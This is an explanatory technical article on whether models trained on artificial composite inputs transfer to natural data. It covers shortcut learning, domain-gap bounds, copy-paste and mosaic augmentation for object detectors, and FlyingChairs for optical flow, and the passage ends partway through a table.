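# Whether skills learned from artificial composite inputs transfer to natural ones

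## What a composite input is and how transfer to natural inputs is measured

A composite input is assembled by a procedure from parts that did not occur together in the world. Suppose a program takes four unrelated photographs (a beach, a kitchen, a red car, a dog), tiles them in that order into a two-by-two grid, numbers them, and attaches the question "What colour is the car in image 3?" Somebody already labelled the car photograph for another purpose, so nobody has to write a new answer. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can then train on a million such grids that no person has ever looked at. Its makers hope that it will do better on natural inputs, whose parts did occur together, such as a photographed street, a recorded conversation, or a real file of related documents. Transfer is the improvement on natural inputs caused by training on composite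 ones. Researchers also make composite inputs by pasting objects onto photographs, adding recordings of single speakers together, or splicing short documents into one long text.

Researchers usually build composite inputs to save money. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-DPO*, built grids of two to nine images from an existing set of single-image questions because multi-image training data were scarce and human annotation was expensive. Researchers also build composites to get exact labels. A program that places an object in a picture can record its outline to the pixel, whereas Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, guessed that correcting by hand all the rough object outlines in MS COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The builder can also choose how many parts an input has, where the answer is and how hard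 the question is.

It is less clear what a model learns from such inputs. The grid question seems to train two skills, finding the part that the question refers to and ignoring the others. Liu and colleagues show a model that failed at this. Asked for the colour of the car in the second image, it gave the colour of a motorcycle in the third. But the grid above contains only one car, so a model can ignore the image number and find any car. The number matters only if another tile also contains a car. A further skill, relating the parts to each other, is harder to learn from such data. "Do images 1 and 3 show the same car?" is a reasonable question about a family album, but across unrelated photographs the answer is always no, so a model can learn to answer no without using the images.

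### Shortcuts and construction artifacts

Both of those tricks are shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on the training inputs but do not use the intended skill and fail elsewhere. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), sorts the rules a network could learn by which data they work on. Some rules do not fit even the training data. Overfitting rules fit it but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts also work on those new examples and fail only when the data change systematically. The intended rule still works after such a change.

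In their toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judge the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or look at the position. A plain three-layer network learned the position rule. A convolutional network could not have done so, because its design makes it largely insensitive to where an object sits, so the rule a network learns depends on the model as well as the data. The three-layer network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and object. Held-out composites from the same assembly program therefore cannot reveal a shortcut, however many of them are tested.

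Natural data contain shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognised cows by the grass under them. They also cite a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and guessed the diagnosis from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Larger and newer models still have this problem. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that models which turn camera images and spoken-style instructions into robot movements still pick up on viewpoint and background, some much more than others. *PragMatch* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which vision-language models answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagrams removed.

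What composites add is a new supply of regularities, the construction artifacts, which the assembly itself leaves in the input. They come from several places:

- **Seams.** A straight line separates two tiles, a hard edge surrounds a pasted object, and the background hiss changes where two recordings meet.
- **The statistics of the parts.** Each part brings along the lighting, noise, length or style of the collection it came from, which may differ from anything the model meets in use.
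- **The arrangement.** The grid is always two by two, the number is always in the corner, or the answer tends to sit in the last document.

An artifact does damage in two ways. It may predict the answer, as position did for the stars and moons. Or it may make the task easier than it should be without predicting the answer, as when a white line between tiles shows the model where one picture stops, a cue missing from a cluttered street scene. Builders can counter both problems by blending the edges and shuffling the positions, or by varying everything irrelevant so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. The latter approach is called domain randomization and became popular through robotics.

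Composites also lack the relations that connect the parts of a natural input. People in a conversation answer each other and wait for pauses, and documents in a legal file cite one another. Parts taken from separate sources have no such relations, and blending cannot create them.

### A bound on the error, and why it seldom helps

The difference between the distribution of the training inputs and that of the inputs met in use is called the domain gap. Learning theory has a well-known result on how much harm it can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model h that belongs to some class of possible models and sorts inputs into two categories. With composites as the source S and natural inputs as the target T, their bound is

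ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate on natural inputs, the quantity of interest. On the right, ε_S(h) is the error rate on composites, which is easy to measure and which training reduces. The term λ is the combined error of the best joint model, the one in the class with the lowest sum of error rates on composites and natural inputs. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both, and training on composites alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for natural inputs.

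Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of composites and some fraction of natural inputs. The divergence term ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of models. The bound follows from three inequalities. The error of h on natural inputs is at most the best joint model's error there plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on composites by at most the divergence term. Their disagreement rate on composites is at most the sum of their error rates on composites.

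In the stars and moons example, the rules "judge by position" and "judge by shape" give the same answer on every training picture but different answers on half of the pictures with random positions, so the divergence term is at least 0.5. The position rule has no training error, and the shape rule makes λ zero. The bound therefore allows an error of 50% or more, and the network's actual error was about 50%.

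When the composites are grids with a visible seam, one model in the class might answer yes if it detects a seam and no otherwise, while another always answers no. They disagree on every composite and on no natural photograph, so the divergence term is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. This happens even if the seam has nothing to do with the answer, because the bound has to cover every model in the class, including the one that relies on the seam. Modern networks are flexible enough that the class always includes such a model.

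The bound is also hard to compute. Estimating λ requires labelled natural inputs, and Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough of those would not need to train on anything else. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a term that grows with the flexibility of the model class. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed about two dozen bounds of this family, picked or adapted four that looked computable, and computed them on a digit-recognition task and an X-ray task. All four came out above 1, which is no guarantee. Some became tight after the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. But they also chose favourable conditions, including that every input possible in the target is possible in the source, and composites with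 a seam in every example violate that condition.

A classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs gives a rough measure of how far apart they are. The better it does, the greater the distance. In experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that this distance tracked the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another, although they had far too little data for the bound itself to be meaningful. The method also works on composites, since a classifier can distinguish added-together speech from real recordings, but it cannot show whether the trained model relies on the difference the classifier found.

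### The comparisons that show transfer

Transfer has to be tested by experiment. At minimum, this means comparing the same model's scores on natural inputs before and after the composite training. A gain can come from something other than the trained skill, such as learning to put answers in the expected format, and a careful study checks for that.

A stricter test compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues did this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), using pictures from an image generator, which are synthetic but not composites. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to recognise types of aircraft. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated images, and to 82.7% with 139,000 real images retrieved from the generator's own training set. On some other tasks, the generated images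 made the model worse. The researchers attributed the shortfall partly to artifacts such as blur and partly to wrong details in the objects. Natural data are not always better, though. *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025) trained models to say where an object is in a picture. A carefully balanced synthetic set improved every encoder-decoder model on real photographs, while naive training on a large set of real photographs seemed to bring in noise and bias.

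Testing a model on both artificial and natural inputs shows how much of a gain transfers. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) tested a model that estimates a spacecraft's orientation from one picture. The model was trained only on rendered images, then tested on rendered images and on photographs of a physical mockup, some taken in soft light and some under a harsh lamp. Random guessing gives an average error of 2.21 radians. Using more training images and richer input features, while leaving the pretrained image network unchanged, cut the error on rendered images from 1.65 to 1.03. Under the harsh lamp, the error fell only from 2.04 to 1.99, hardly more than the variation between training runs. Training the last stage of the image network as well cut the error on rendered images further, to 0.32, and 63% of this gain carried over to the harsh lamp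 and 83% to the soft light. Improvements that look similar on synthetic data can therefore have very different effects on real data, and the difference shows up only when the model is tested on real data too.

The remaining comparison keeps the parts of the input and changes only how they are combined, or keeps the question and changes only its surroundings. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the second kind. Each of its 270 questions has its answer in one real document. The paper tests each question with that document alone, and again with two or four distractors, which are documents not needed for the answer. Related distractors are on the same topic as the question. Unrelated ones are taken from the related distractors of other questions, so that the two types match in length and origin. GPT-5 mini answered 74.8% of questions correctly with four unrelated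 distractors and 70.7% with four related ones. The effect is small, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with four related distractors than with four unrelated ones, but length is unlikely to explain such differences. The equivalent for a training experiment is to train a second model on the same photographs one at a time. If it gains as much as the model trained on grids, combining the photographs into grids did not help.

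To see how the comparisons work together, suppose a team trains a model on the numbered grids, then tests it both on new grids and on 1,000 questions about real catalogue pages with several pictures each.

| Model (invented figures) | Correct on grids | Correct on catalogue pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| Trained on grids | 70% | 52% |
| Trained on the same photographs, one at a time | 54% | 52% |
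| Trained on equally many catalogue pages | 58% | 62% |

Training on the grids raised scores by 20 points on grids but only 2 on catalogue pages, where the same quantity of natural data raised them by 12. Grid scores alone would not show this difference. The 2-point gain is probably not due to the grids, since training on the single photographs produces it too. It may also be noise, because the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 1,000 questions.

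These results don't prove that the model uses a shortcut. The team could test for one by moving the numbers from the corners of the tiles to captions underneath. If the grid score drops from 70% to 55%, the model had learned something about corners. If it stays near 70%, the model does find the numbered picture, and catalogue pages must be hard for some other reason, perhaps because they require relating a picture to the text beside it.

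### Training methods and assembled benchmarks

Such comparisons have to keep the training method fixed, because the method alone can decide the outcome. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained further to reproduce given answers word by word, often with a worked solution. In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model writes its own solutions, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes the solutions that scored well more likely. Composites suit reinforcement learning because the program that assembles them also supplies the correct answers. However, only the final answer is checked, so a solution that reaches the correct answer by a shortcut earns the full reward.

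Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on questions that take several steps, such as naming the nephew of the friend of whoever likes birdwatching. In their main data set, the model reads 25 template-generated articles about invented people. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores on questions about the invented worlds, but the gains did not carry over to questions about the real world. Reinforcement learning on the invented worlds raised the smallest model's scores on real-world benchmarks by between 56% and 131% of their starting values. Reinforcement learning on real questions from the same benchmarks raised scores further. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the difference between the two methods may change in larger models.

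The five "real-world" benchmarks that Kabra and colleagues used also consist of composite inputs. The facts in most of these tests are real, but the versions used surround the needed paragraphs with irrelevant ones, and one benchmark, MuSiQue, makes its multi-step questions by joining single-step questions together. Training had already involved picking the right articles out of a larger set. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer from invented facts to real ones, but weaker evidence of transfer to a file of documents that somebody actually compiled.

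Many benchmarks share this weakness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Leave No Document Behind*, complained that tests of long-text reading mostly padded short questions with irrelevant text, which left the evidence in one place and let a model ignore the rest. Their own test draws on financial reports, court cases and academic papers, with about 11 documents per question. In 250 of its 1,600 questions, a single document still holds the answer and the others, from the same field, are noise. In the rest, a model has to find and combine evidence from several documents. Some of these questions follow one company's reports over several years or a chain of papers that cite each other. These relations existed before any researcher collected the documents. MUDDLE, by contrast, is a composite test made of real documents. That is the right choice for isolating the effect of a distractor's topic,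 but a good score on MUDDLE would not by itself count as transfer to natural inputs.

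## Object detectors trained on pasted objects and tiled photographs

An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It learns from photographs in which people have drawn the boxes by hand. To get more training pictures, researchers cut labelled objects out of one photograph and paste them into another, or tile several labelled photographs into one, and a program computes the new boxes. Researchers can easily check whether these composites help with natural inputs, because they have large collections of hand-labelled photographs to test on.

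Nearly all the scores below are average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with a hand-drawn box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, reaches some threshold, often 0.5. The detector's boxes are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects found so far. Average precision is the mean of precision over all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100, and researchers then average it over the kinds of object. On COCO, whose 118,000 training photographs most of this work uses, they also average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower scores, so scores are comparable only within one test.

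### Pasted objects and their seams

*Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) is about detecting particular products in kitchens, such as one brand of cereal. This is called instance detection, whereas category detection means finding any member of a class, such as any cereal box. Training data for instance detection are scarce because the internet has plenty of photographs of cups, for example, but few of one particular cup.

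"Cut, Paste and Learn" used BigBIRD, a collection with 600 photographs of each product from many angles. A separate network trained on other products cut the product out of each photograph, so nobody had to draw outlines. A program then pasted the cut-outs onto 1,548 photographs of indoor scenes at random positions, sizes and angles. It let some products overlap and others run off the edge of the picture, and it did not try to place them realistically, such as a cup on a table. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, on the roughly 6,000 labelled pictures this produced. The detector had already been trained on the natural photographs in COCO, so it only had to learn the new products from the composites.

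Faster R-CNN evaluates each region of a picture mainly by the features inside it. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore expected that a pasted product would only have to look right with the pixels around it, wherever it was in the room. But this reliance on local features also makes seams a problem. A plain cut-out has a sharp outline, often with a thin rim of its old background, unlike anything else in the scene. The detector can then find every labelled product by this outline, which is missing in natural photographs. It still has to tell the products apart, but it no longer has to learn how they differ from the clutter around them.

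Blurring every outline in the same way does not fully solve this, because a uniform blur is also a cue. So the researchers rendered the same scene three times, changing only how the products were blended into the background. The correct boxes stay the same while the edges differ, so no single type of edge predicts a box. Kassel and Werman (2021), in *DeePaste*, later repeated most of these comparisons and added another method. They erased a thin ring around each pasted object and filled it using an inpainting network trained on similar scenes to complete missing pixels. Both teams tested on real photographs from GMU Kitchen, which covers nine kitchens.

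| Blending in the training pictures | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian blur along the edge | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson blending, which also adapts the object's colours | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Inpainted ring | not tested | 73.7 |
| Several kinds, each scene rendered once | 72.4 | not tested |
| Several kinds, each scene rendered repeatedly | 73.7 | 73.9 |
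| The same, with inpainting among the kinds | not tested | 77.8 |

The full method beats no blending by 7.8 points. Since the products and backgrounds stay the same and the test uses real photographs, this is good evidence that the seams hurt detection. Most of the gain, 6.5 points, comes from mixing several kinds of blending, and only 1.3 from repeating each scene. Poisson blending alone is worse than no blending, although it produces smoother pictures. Kassel and Werman noticed that it often hides large parts of the object. Their inpainted ring, which makes the seam more natural, does as well alone as the whole mixture without it, which makes the seam vary. Using both does better still.

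Overlap between products mattered more than seams. When Dwibedi and colleagues stopped letting products overlap, the score fell from 73.7 to 63.1, a bigger loss than from leaving out the blending. Kitchens are crowded, and a detector that has only seen whole products misses half-hidden ones. Adding distractors, here other pasted products without labels, raised the score to 76.2. Distractors add clutter, and they also have seams, so a seam no longer guarantees that a labeled product is present.

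### Composites against real photographs

The score of 76.2 was lower than the 86.3 the same detector reached when trained on real photographs from GMU Kitchen. Training on both kinds of data raised the score to 88.8. A detector trained on another team's composites, which did place objects on flat surfaces, scored only 51.7, though those composites also used different backgrounds.

The real training photographs had an advantage in this test because they came from the same collection as the test photographs. Six of the collection's nine kitchens were used for training and the other three for testing. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore also tested on Active Vision, a collection of 17,556 photographs not used in training. Six products appear in both collections.

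| Share of the real GMU photographs used | Real photographs alone | With composites added |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 43.2 |
| 40% | 38.2 | 50.8 |
| 70% | 39.4 | 50.6 |
| All | 41.9 | 51.1 |

Detectors trained on composites alone now score 5.4 points below those trained on real photographs, instead of 10.1. With a tenth of the real photographs added, they beat detectors trained on the full real set. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so longer training does not explain the gain. The researchers found that the detector trained on real photographs mostly missed products seen from unusual angles, which the photographers had rarely captured. The composites include those angles because a program rotates the cut-outs at random. With only six products, the averages are rough, and scores vary widely between products. Training on composites scored twice as high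 as training on real photographs for a granola bar, but half as high for a bag of rice. Still, adding composites helped at every share of real data.

### Does an object need its usual surroundings?

A particular cereal box looks much the same on a table and on a ceiling, but boats differ far more from each other, and the water around them helps a detector recognise them. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, tried random pasting on category detection, using 1,464 photographs from the 20-category VOC 2012 collection. They trained a separate detector for each category, and when a photograph didn't contain that category, they pasted one or two objects into it at random places half the time. Average precision fell from 58.0 to 56.9. In a preliminary experiment, they had also tried several kinds of blending, with and without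 distractors, and no combination beat ordinary training.

The effect of random pasting varied widely around the average. The score for birds, which appear in many settings, rose from 48.8 to 55.1. The score for boats fell from 47.8 to 41.9, and the score for tables fell from 61.0 to 45.3. Tables alone account for about two thirds of the total loss.

The researchers then trained a second network to predict what a masked box contains from the picture around it. The network scored 200 random boxes in each photograph, and the researchers pasted objects only into those where some category scored above 0.8. Guided placement raised the average to 62.0. In a longer version of the paper, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), a revised procedure reached 64.0.

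Random placement changes the surroundings and adds seams, so either could have caused the loss. Two further tests on five categories separate these effects. In the first, Dvornik and colleagues removed every photograph that showed the category naturally and trained only on objects pasted into random scenes. The average score fell from 50.7 to 33.8. (The paper gives the first average as 48.7, which does not match its category scores.) In the second, they enlarged each object by 20 to 50% and pasted it back over itself, so that every object had a seam but kept its surroundings. The average rose slightly, to 51.6, and in the longer version of the paper, the average over all 20 categories rose from 58.0 to 59.7. Seams therefore did little harm, at least with the mixture of blending methods the team used, and the missing surroundings explain most of the drop.

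By contrast, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) found in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* that random placement helped. They picked two training photographs, resized and flipped each at random, and copied a random subset of the objects from one onto the other, so giraffes could appear among football players. Across seven models on COCO, this raised average precision by 1.3 points for boxes and 0.8 for outlines. Blending the edges of the pasted objects made no difference. Both the baseline and the copy-paste models trained until their scores stopped rising, so the baseline was not undertrained.

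Several explanations for the disagreement are possible, and the published numbers rule some of them out.

The difference in task explains why Dwibedi and colleagues succeeded where Dvornik and colleagues failed, but it does not explain the newer result from Ghiasi and colleagues. Despite its name, instance segmentation means outlining each separate object of a category, so Ghiasi and colleagues worked with categories, as Dvornik and colleagues did.

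Data set size does not explain the disagreement over random placement either. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* also reports results on COCO, which has 80 times as many photographs as the VOC subset. Random placement lowered the box score of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, from 38.6 to 36.9, while guided placement raised it to 39.1. Ghiasi and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN on the same photographs with a similar image network, and random placement raised the score from 47.2 to 48.2. Their gains grew as the data shrank, reaching 4.8 points with a tenth of COCO. That is still about eight times the size of the VOC subset, so very small data sets may behave differently.

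Mixing with natural examples is a better candidate explanation. In the VOC experiment, objects were pasted onto photographs with no natural example of the category, so the only boat in a picture might be in a living room. Ghiasi and colleagues pasted onto photographs that kept their labelled objects, so most of their pictures still showed some objects in their usual settings. This would also explain why blending made no difference in their results. Many labelled objects had no seam, so a detector that relied on seams would have missed them during training. The severe loss when no natural examples remained also fits this explanation. But mixing does not easily explain the opposite results on COCO, where both studies had plenty of natural examples.

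The remaining possible explanation is the training recipe. Ghiasi and colleagues resized pictures by factors from 0.1 to 2 and trained for up to 576 epochs, or passes through the data, while the longest Mask R-CNN run in the earlier work lasted about 49. Longer training cannot fully explain the different results, since they also saw gains with schedules of 24 to 36 epochs. Their pasting may also be less random than it sounds. They compute the new picture as α·I₁ + (1 − α)·I₂, where α is 1 inside the copied objects and 0 elsewhere. Because each picture is resized and cropped as a whole, objects copied together keep their arrangement, and a rider may stay on the horse. No experiment has settled which of these differences matters. An experiment to find out would need to change the settings of one recipe to those of the other, one at a time.

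As long as natural photographs stay in the training set, random placement raises or lowers scores by a point or two on average. Without them, it lowered scores by 17 points. Random pasting also helps most where natural examples are rare. On LVIS, a collection with 1,203 categories, the best model of Ghiasi and colleagues gained 6.1 points for outlining objects in rare categories and 2.1 for those in frequent ones. Varied backgrounds seem to help too. When Ghiasi and colleagues pasted COCO objects onto a larger pool of photographs that a model had labelled, the gain was 0.8 points, compared with 0.4 for pasting onto COCO photographs.

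*Bg-Mix* (Srivastava, Grah and colleagues, November 2026) varies both the edges and the placement of pasted objects. The task is detecting viruses in electron microscope images, where a data set typically has a few hundred labelled pictures. The researchers trained a detector on each of the 36 combinations of three ways of getting an empty background, two kinds of edge and six kinds of placement. Hard edges did about as well as blurred ones, with average gains of 1.1 and 0.8 points over ordinary training. Placement mattered more, with an average gain of 2.0 points when objects kept their original positions on a new background and less than one point for most of the random arrangements.

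In their data, each image contains a single type of virus. Pasting viruses onto backgrounds from the same type gained only 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 for using any background. The boat results would suggest the opposite. This is possibly because the background in these samples reflects how a laboratory prepared them more than which virus they contain, so mixing backgrounds across types removes a shortcut, much like the hospital tokens on X-rays. But the gaps are small, and neighbouring combinations differ by two points for no obvious reason. The best combination scored 58.3 against a baseline of 55.7, and choosing the best of 36 probably exaggerates the gain. On a second data set, the method worked only when it changed one training image in a hundred, and the 0.8-point gain may well be noise.

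### Four photographs in one

Tiling photographs does not require object outlines. The standard method is mosaic augmentation, which *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) popularized with a fast detector, although *YOLOX* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) credits an earlier software package with the idea. A program divides a canvas into four parts around a movable centre, fills each part with a different training photograph, and adjusts the objects' bounding boxes to match. According to *YOLOv4*, this shows the detector objects next to unfamiliar surroundings and lets each training step draw on four times as many photographs, which helps when memory limits the number of images per step. On COCO, mosaic alone raised average precision from 38.0 to 39.1.

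Tiling photographs also shrinks the objects in them. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, as large above 96 × 96 = 9,216, and as medium in between. If the program halves the width and height of each photograph so that four fit into the frame of one, a medium object of 60 × 60 = 3,600 pixels becomes a small one of 30 × 30 = 900. Every square object between 32 and 64 pixels wide moves from medium to small, and every one between 96 and 192 pixels wide moves from large to medium. The detector therefore trains on many more small objects, which are hard to detect.

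Detection of large objects suffers, because in a frame 640 pixels wide, no object in such a mosaic can be wider than 320 pixels, while a bus in an ordinary photograph may fill the whole frame. Implementations reduce this problem in different ways. The version described in *Class Imbalance in Object Detection* (2024) crops the photographs, which keeps the objects at full size but cuts some of them off at the internal borders. Ge and colleagues resize the mosaic by a random factor from 0.1 to 2, so an object 60 pixels wide can end up between 6 and 120 pixels wide. Either way, a mosaic has more objects than a normal photograph, in different sizes, with more of them cut off.

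The straight borders between photographs in a mosaic are as visible as the seams around pasted objects, but they do not mark where the bounding boxes are. A mosaic is therefore unlikely to teach the shortcut that worried Dwibedi and colleagues. It instead creates a domain gap, which is easier to fix.

### Ending on ordinary photographs

Ge and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and switched the composites off for the last 15. They used mosaic and MixUp, which overlays two photographs so that both show through. Adding the two methods and switching them off at the end raised average precision from 39.6 to 42.0, but they did not report how much of the gain came from switching them off.

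In *RTMDet*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of switching from composite images to single photographs late in training. They trained with mosaic and MixUp for 280 epochs, then with randomly resized and cropped single photographs for the last 20. For comparison, they also trained with one kind of image throughout.

| First 280 epochs | Last 20 epochs | Small model | Large model |
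|---|---|---|---|
| Single photographs | Single photographs | 42.3 | 46.7 |
| Composites | Composites | 41.9 | 49.8 |
| Composites | Single photographs | 43.9 | 51.3 |

The switch to ordinary photographs raises the small model's score by 2.0 points and the large model's by 1.5, though it affects less than 7% of the training. The small model does slightly worse when trained on composites throughout than on single photographs throughout, but 20 epochs of ordinary photographs put it 1.6 points ahead. It had evidently learned something useful from the composites, but a poor fit to ordinary photographs was hiding this. Lyu and colleagues similarly explain that composites are a stronger form of training but also noisy, and may lie outside the real distribution. Because they switched off mosaic and MixUp together, it is not clear how much of the misfit came from each.

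*On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* reports that Mask R-CNN, trained on COCO, did not improve when a constant share of its training images contained pasted objects, even with guided placement. It improved by 0.5 points only when that share fell steadily from one half to zero during training.

Finishing training on ordinary pictures has since become common. *DART* (2024), a system for building detectors with little manual labelling, uses mosaics for every training picture until the last 10 of 60 epochs. *RT-DETRv2* (2024) switches off several strong distortions other than mosaic, and only for the last two epochs. *C2PSA-Enhanced YOLOv11 Architecture* (2025), which deals with cotton diseases, phases out mosaic and MixUp gradually and uses a higher share of mosaics for categories with small targets. Other systems mix mosaics and ordinary pictures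 throughout training. In *CP2M* (2025), which uses aerial photographs, the training program decides at random whether each sample will be a mosaic.

Heavy compositing can also hurt a small model. Ge and colleagues' smallest model scored 24.0 with MixUp and a wide range of sizes, and 25.3 after they dropped MixUp and narrowed the range. For a large model, MixUp added 0.9 points and pasting cut-out objects instead added 0.8, so MixUp's simple overlay did as well as the cut-outs, which need an outline for every object.

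### Newer detectors and generated parts

Many recent detectors belong to the DETR family, which makes a fixed number of predictions for each picture and matches every labelled object to exactly one of them. Mosaics used to work poorly with these detectors. *DEYO* (2024) notes that mosaics usually lower their scores, and reports a gain of only 0.2 points from them after an initial phase of more conventional training.

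More recent work uses composites more to add objects to each training image than to show objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose a detector matches each object to one prediction and makes 300 predictions for a photograph with seven objects. Only seven predictions have an object to learn from, and the other 293 count as empty. A mosaic of four such photographs has 28 objects, so four times as many predictions learn from an object at each step. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (2025) describes this use of mosaic and MixUp and adds a method called Copy-Blend, which pastes in new objects without their backgrounds. Copy-Blend mixes each new object with the picture underneath instead of covering it, as ordinary copy-paste does, and according to the paper this works better for this purpose.

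*OV-DEIM* (2026), a detector that looks for whatever objects a user names in words, also trains mostly on composites. It uses mosaics with a probability of 0.75, and uses MixUp and a new method called GridSynthetic with a probability of 0.125 each. Its developers tested it on COCO and LVIS without training it on either.

Image generators can now produce either the object or the background of a composite while the other stays real. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 method that keeps the photographed, labelled objects and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint a new background around them, so the bounding boxes stay exact. *RailGen* (2026) instead generates small foreign objects for real railway scenes, to train a detector that looks for obstacles on the track. This may be the only practical choice for obstacles, because few people have photographed them on a railway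 line, but the detector then depends on how faithfully the generator draws small objects.

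## Optical flow learned from chairs pasted onto photographs

Optical flow is the motion of each pixel between two frames of a video. For every pixel in the first frame, a flow estimate gives an arrow to where the same piece of the scene is in the second, even if that piece is now hidden or outside the picture. Flow networks learned a usable skill from pasted objects alone, whereas object detectors did much worse when trained without natural examples.

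Researchers had little choice but to use synthetic images, because nobody can correctly label the motion of every pixel by hand. *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (Reijalt, Gielisse et al., 2026) notes that labelling even tens of points in a few seconds of video takes several hours. KITTI, a benchmark filmed from a moving car, combines a camera with a laser scanner. In a rigid scene, the car's movement determines where each scanned point goes, but this covers only about half of the pixels. The 2012 edition has 194 labelled pairs of frames, and the 2015 edition has 200.

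The other main benchmark, Sintel, has 1,041 labelled pairs from a computer-animated film. Its Final version includes motion blur and fog, which its Clean version lacks. Because Sintel is rendered, only KITTI of the two tests transfer to natural inputs. Nikolenko describes a study by Meister and Kondermann in which real and carefully rendered scenes gave about the same average error, but the errors occurred in different places.

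### How FlyingChairs was made

Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015), in *FlowNet*, trained the first networks to compute flow directly from two images. Their program made the 22,872 training pairs of the FlyingChairs data set in these steps:

1. Take one of 964 photographs of cities, landscapes and mountains as the background.
2. Paste 16 to 24 chairs at random places and sizes, using renderings of 809 chair models from 62 angles each.
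3. Draw a random shift, rotation and zoom for the background and another for each chair, and apply them to get the second frame. The chairs also move with the background, as if the camera had moved.
4. Compute the flow from these motions, and cut the result into quarters to get four smaller pairs.

Step 4 needs no estimation. If a motion takes the point x to Ax + t, where the matrix A holds the rotation and zoom and t is the shift, the flow at x is Ax + t − x. Suppose a chair grows by 10% around its centre and shifts 5 pixels to the right, while the background stands still. A point 50 pixels to the right of the centre moves 10 pixels, and a point 50 pixels to the left doesn't move. The label is exact even where another chair covers the point in the second frame.

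The standard score is the endpoint error, the distance in pixels between the tips of the predicted and true arrows, averaged over all pixels. Fischer and colleagues trained two networks on the chairs alone. FlowNetS takes the two frames stacked together, and FlowNetC has an extra layer that compares patches of one frame with patches of the other. LDOF and EpicFlow are older methods designed by hand.

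| Endpoint error | Sintel Clean | Sintel Final | KITTI 2012 | New FlyingChairs pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetS | 4.50 | 5.45 | 8.26 | 2.71 |
| FlowNetC | 4.31 | 5.87 | 9.35 | 2.19 |
| LDOF | 4.29 | 6.42 | 13.73 | 3.47 |
| EpicFlow | 2.40 | 3.70 | 3.47 | 2.94 |

Both networks beat LDOF on KITTI, which consists of real driving footage and contains no chairs. They beat EpicFlow on new chair pictures but had more than twice its error on KITTI, so much of their advantage did not transfer. The Sintel scores slightly overstate how well the networks transfer, because Fischer and colleagues had tuned the random motions in the training data to be about as large as those in Sintel.

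More realistic training data did not produce better results at the dataset sizes available. *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* (Mayer, Ilg and colleagues, 2018) reports that a network trained on 908 pairs from Sintel had an error of 6.42 on the remaining Sintel pairs, compared with 5.73 for the same network trained on FlyingChairs.

### Simple scenes first

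The same group then built FlyingThings3D, introduced in *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks for Disparity, Optical Flow* (2015). It shows 3D models of everyday objects flying along random paths in front of simple geometric shapes, with a moving camera and realistic lighting. Despite the data set's greater complexity, Ilg, Mayer and colleagues found in *FlowNet 2.0* (2016) that training on it alone gave worse results than training on the chairs alone, and that it helped only when used after the chairs. The first two columns below show their results for FlowNetS. The last column is from Mayer and colleagues, who used a smaller version of FlowNetC and also tried the reverse order.

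| Training data | Sintel Clean | KITTI 2015 | Sintel Clean, small FlowNetC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs only | 4.21 | 14.28 | 4.15 |
| Things only | 4.50 | 16.10 | 4.93 |
| Equal mixture | 4.10 | 15.57 | 4.25 |
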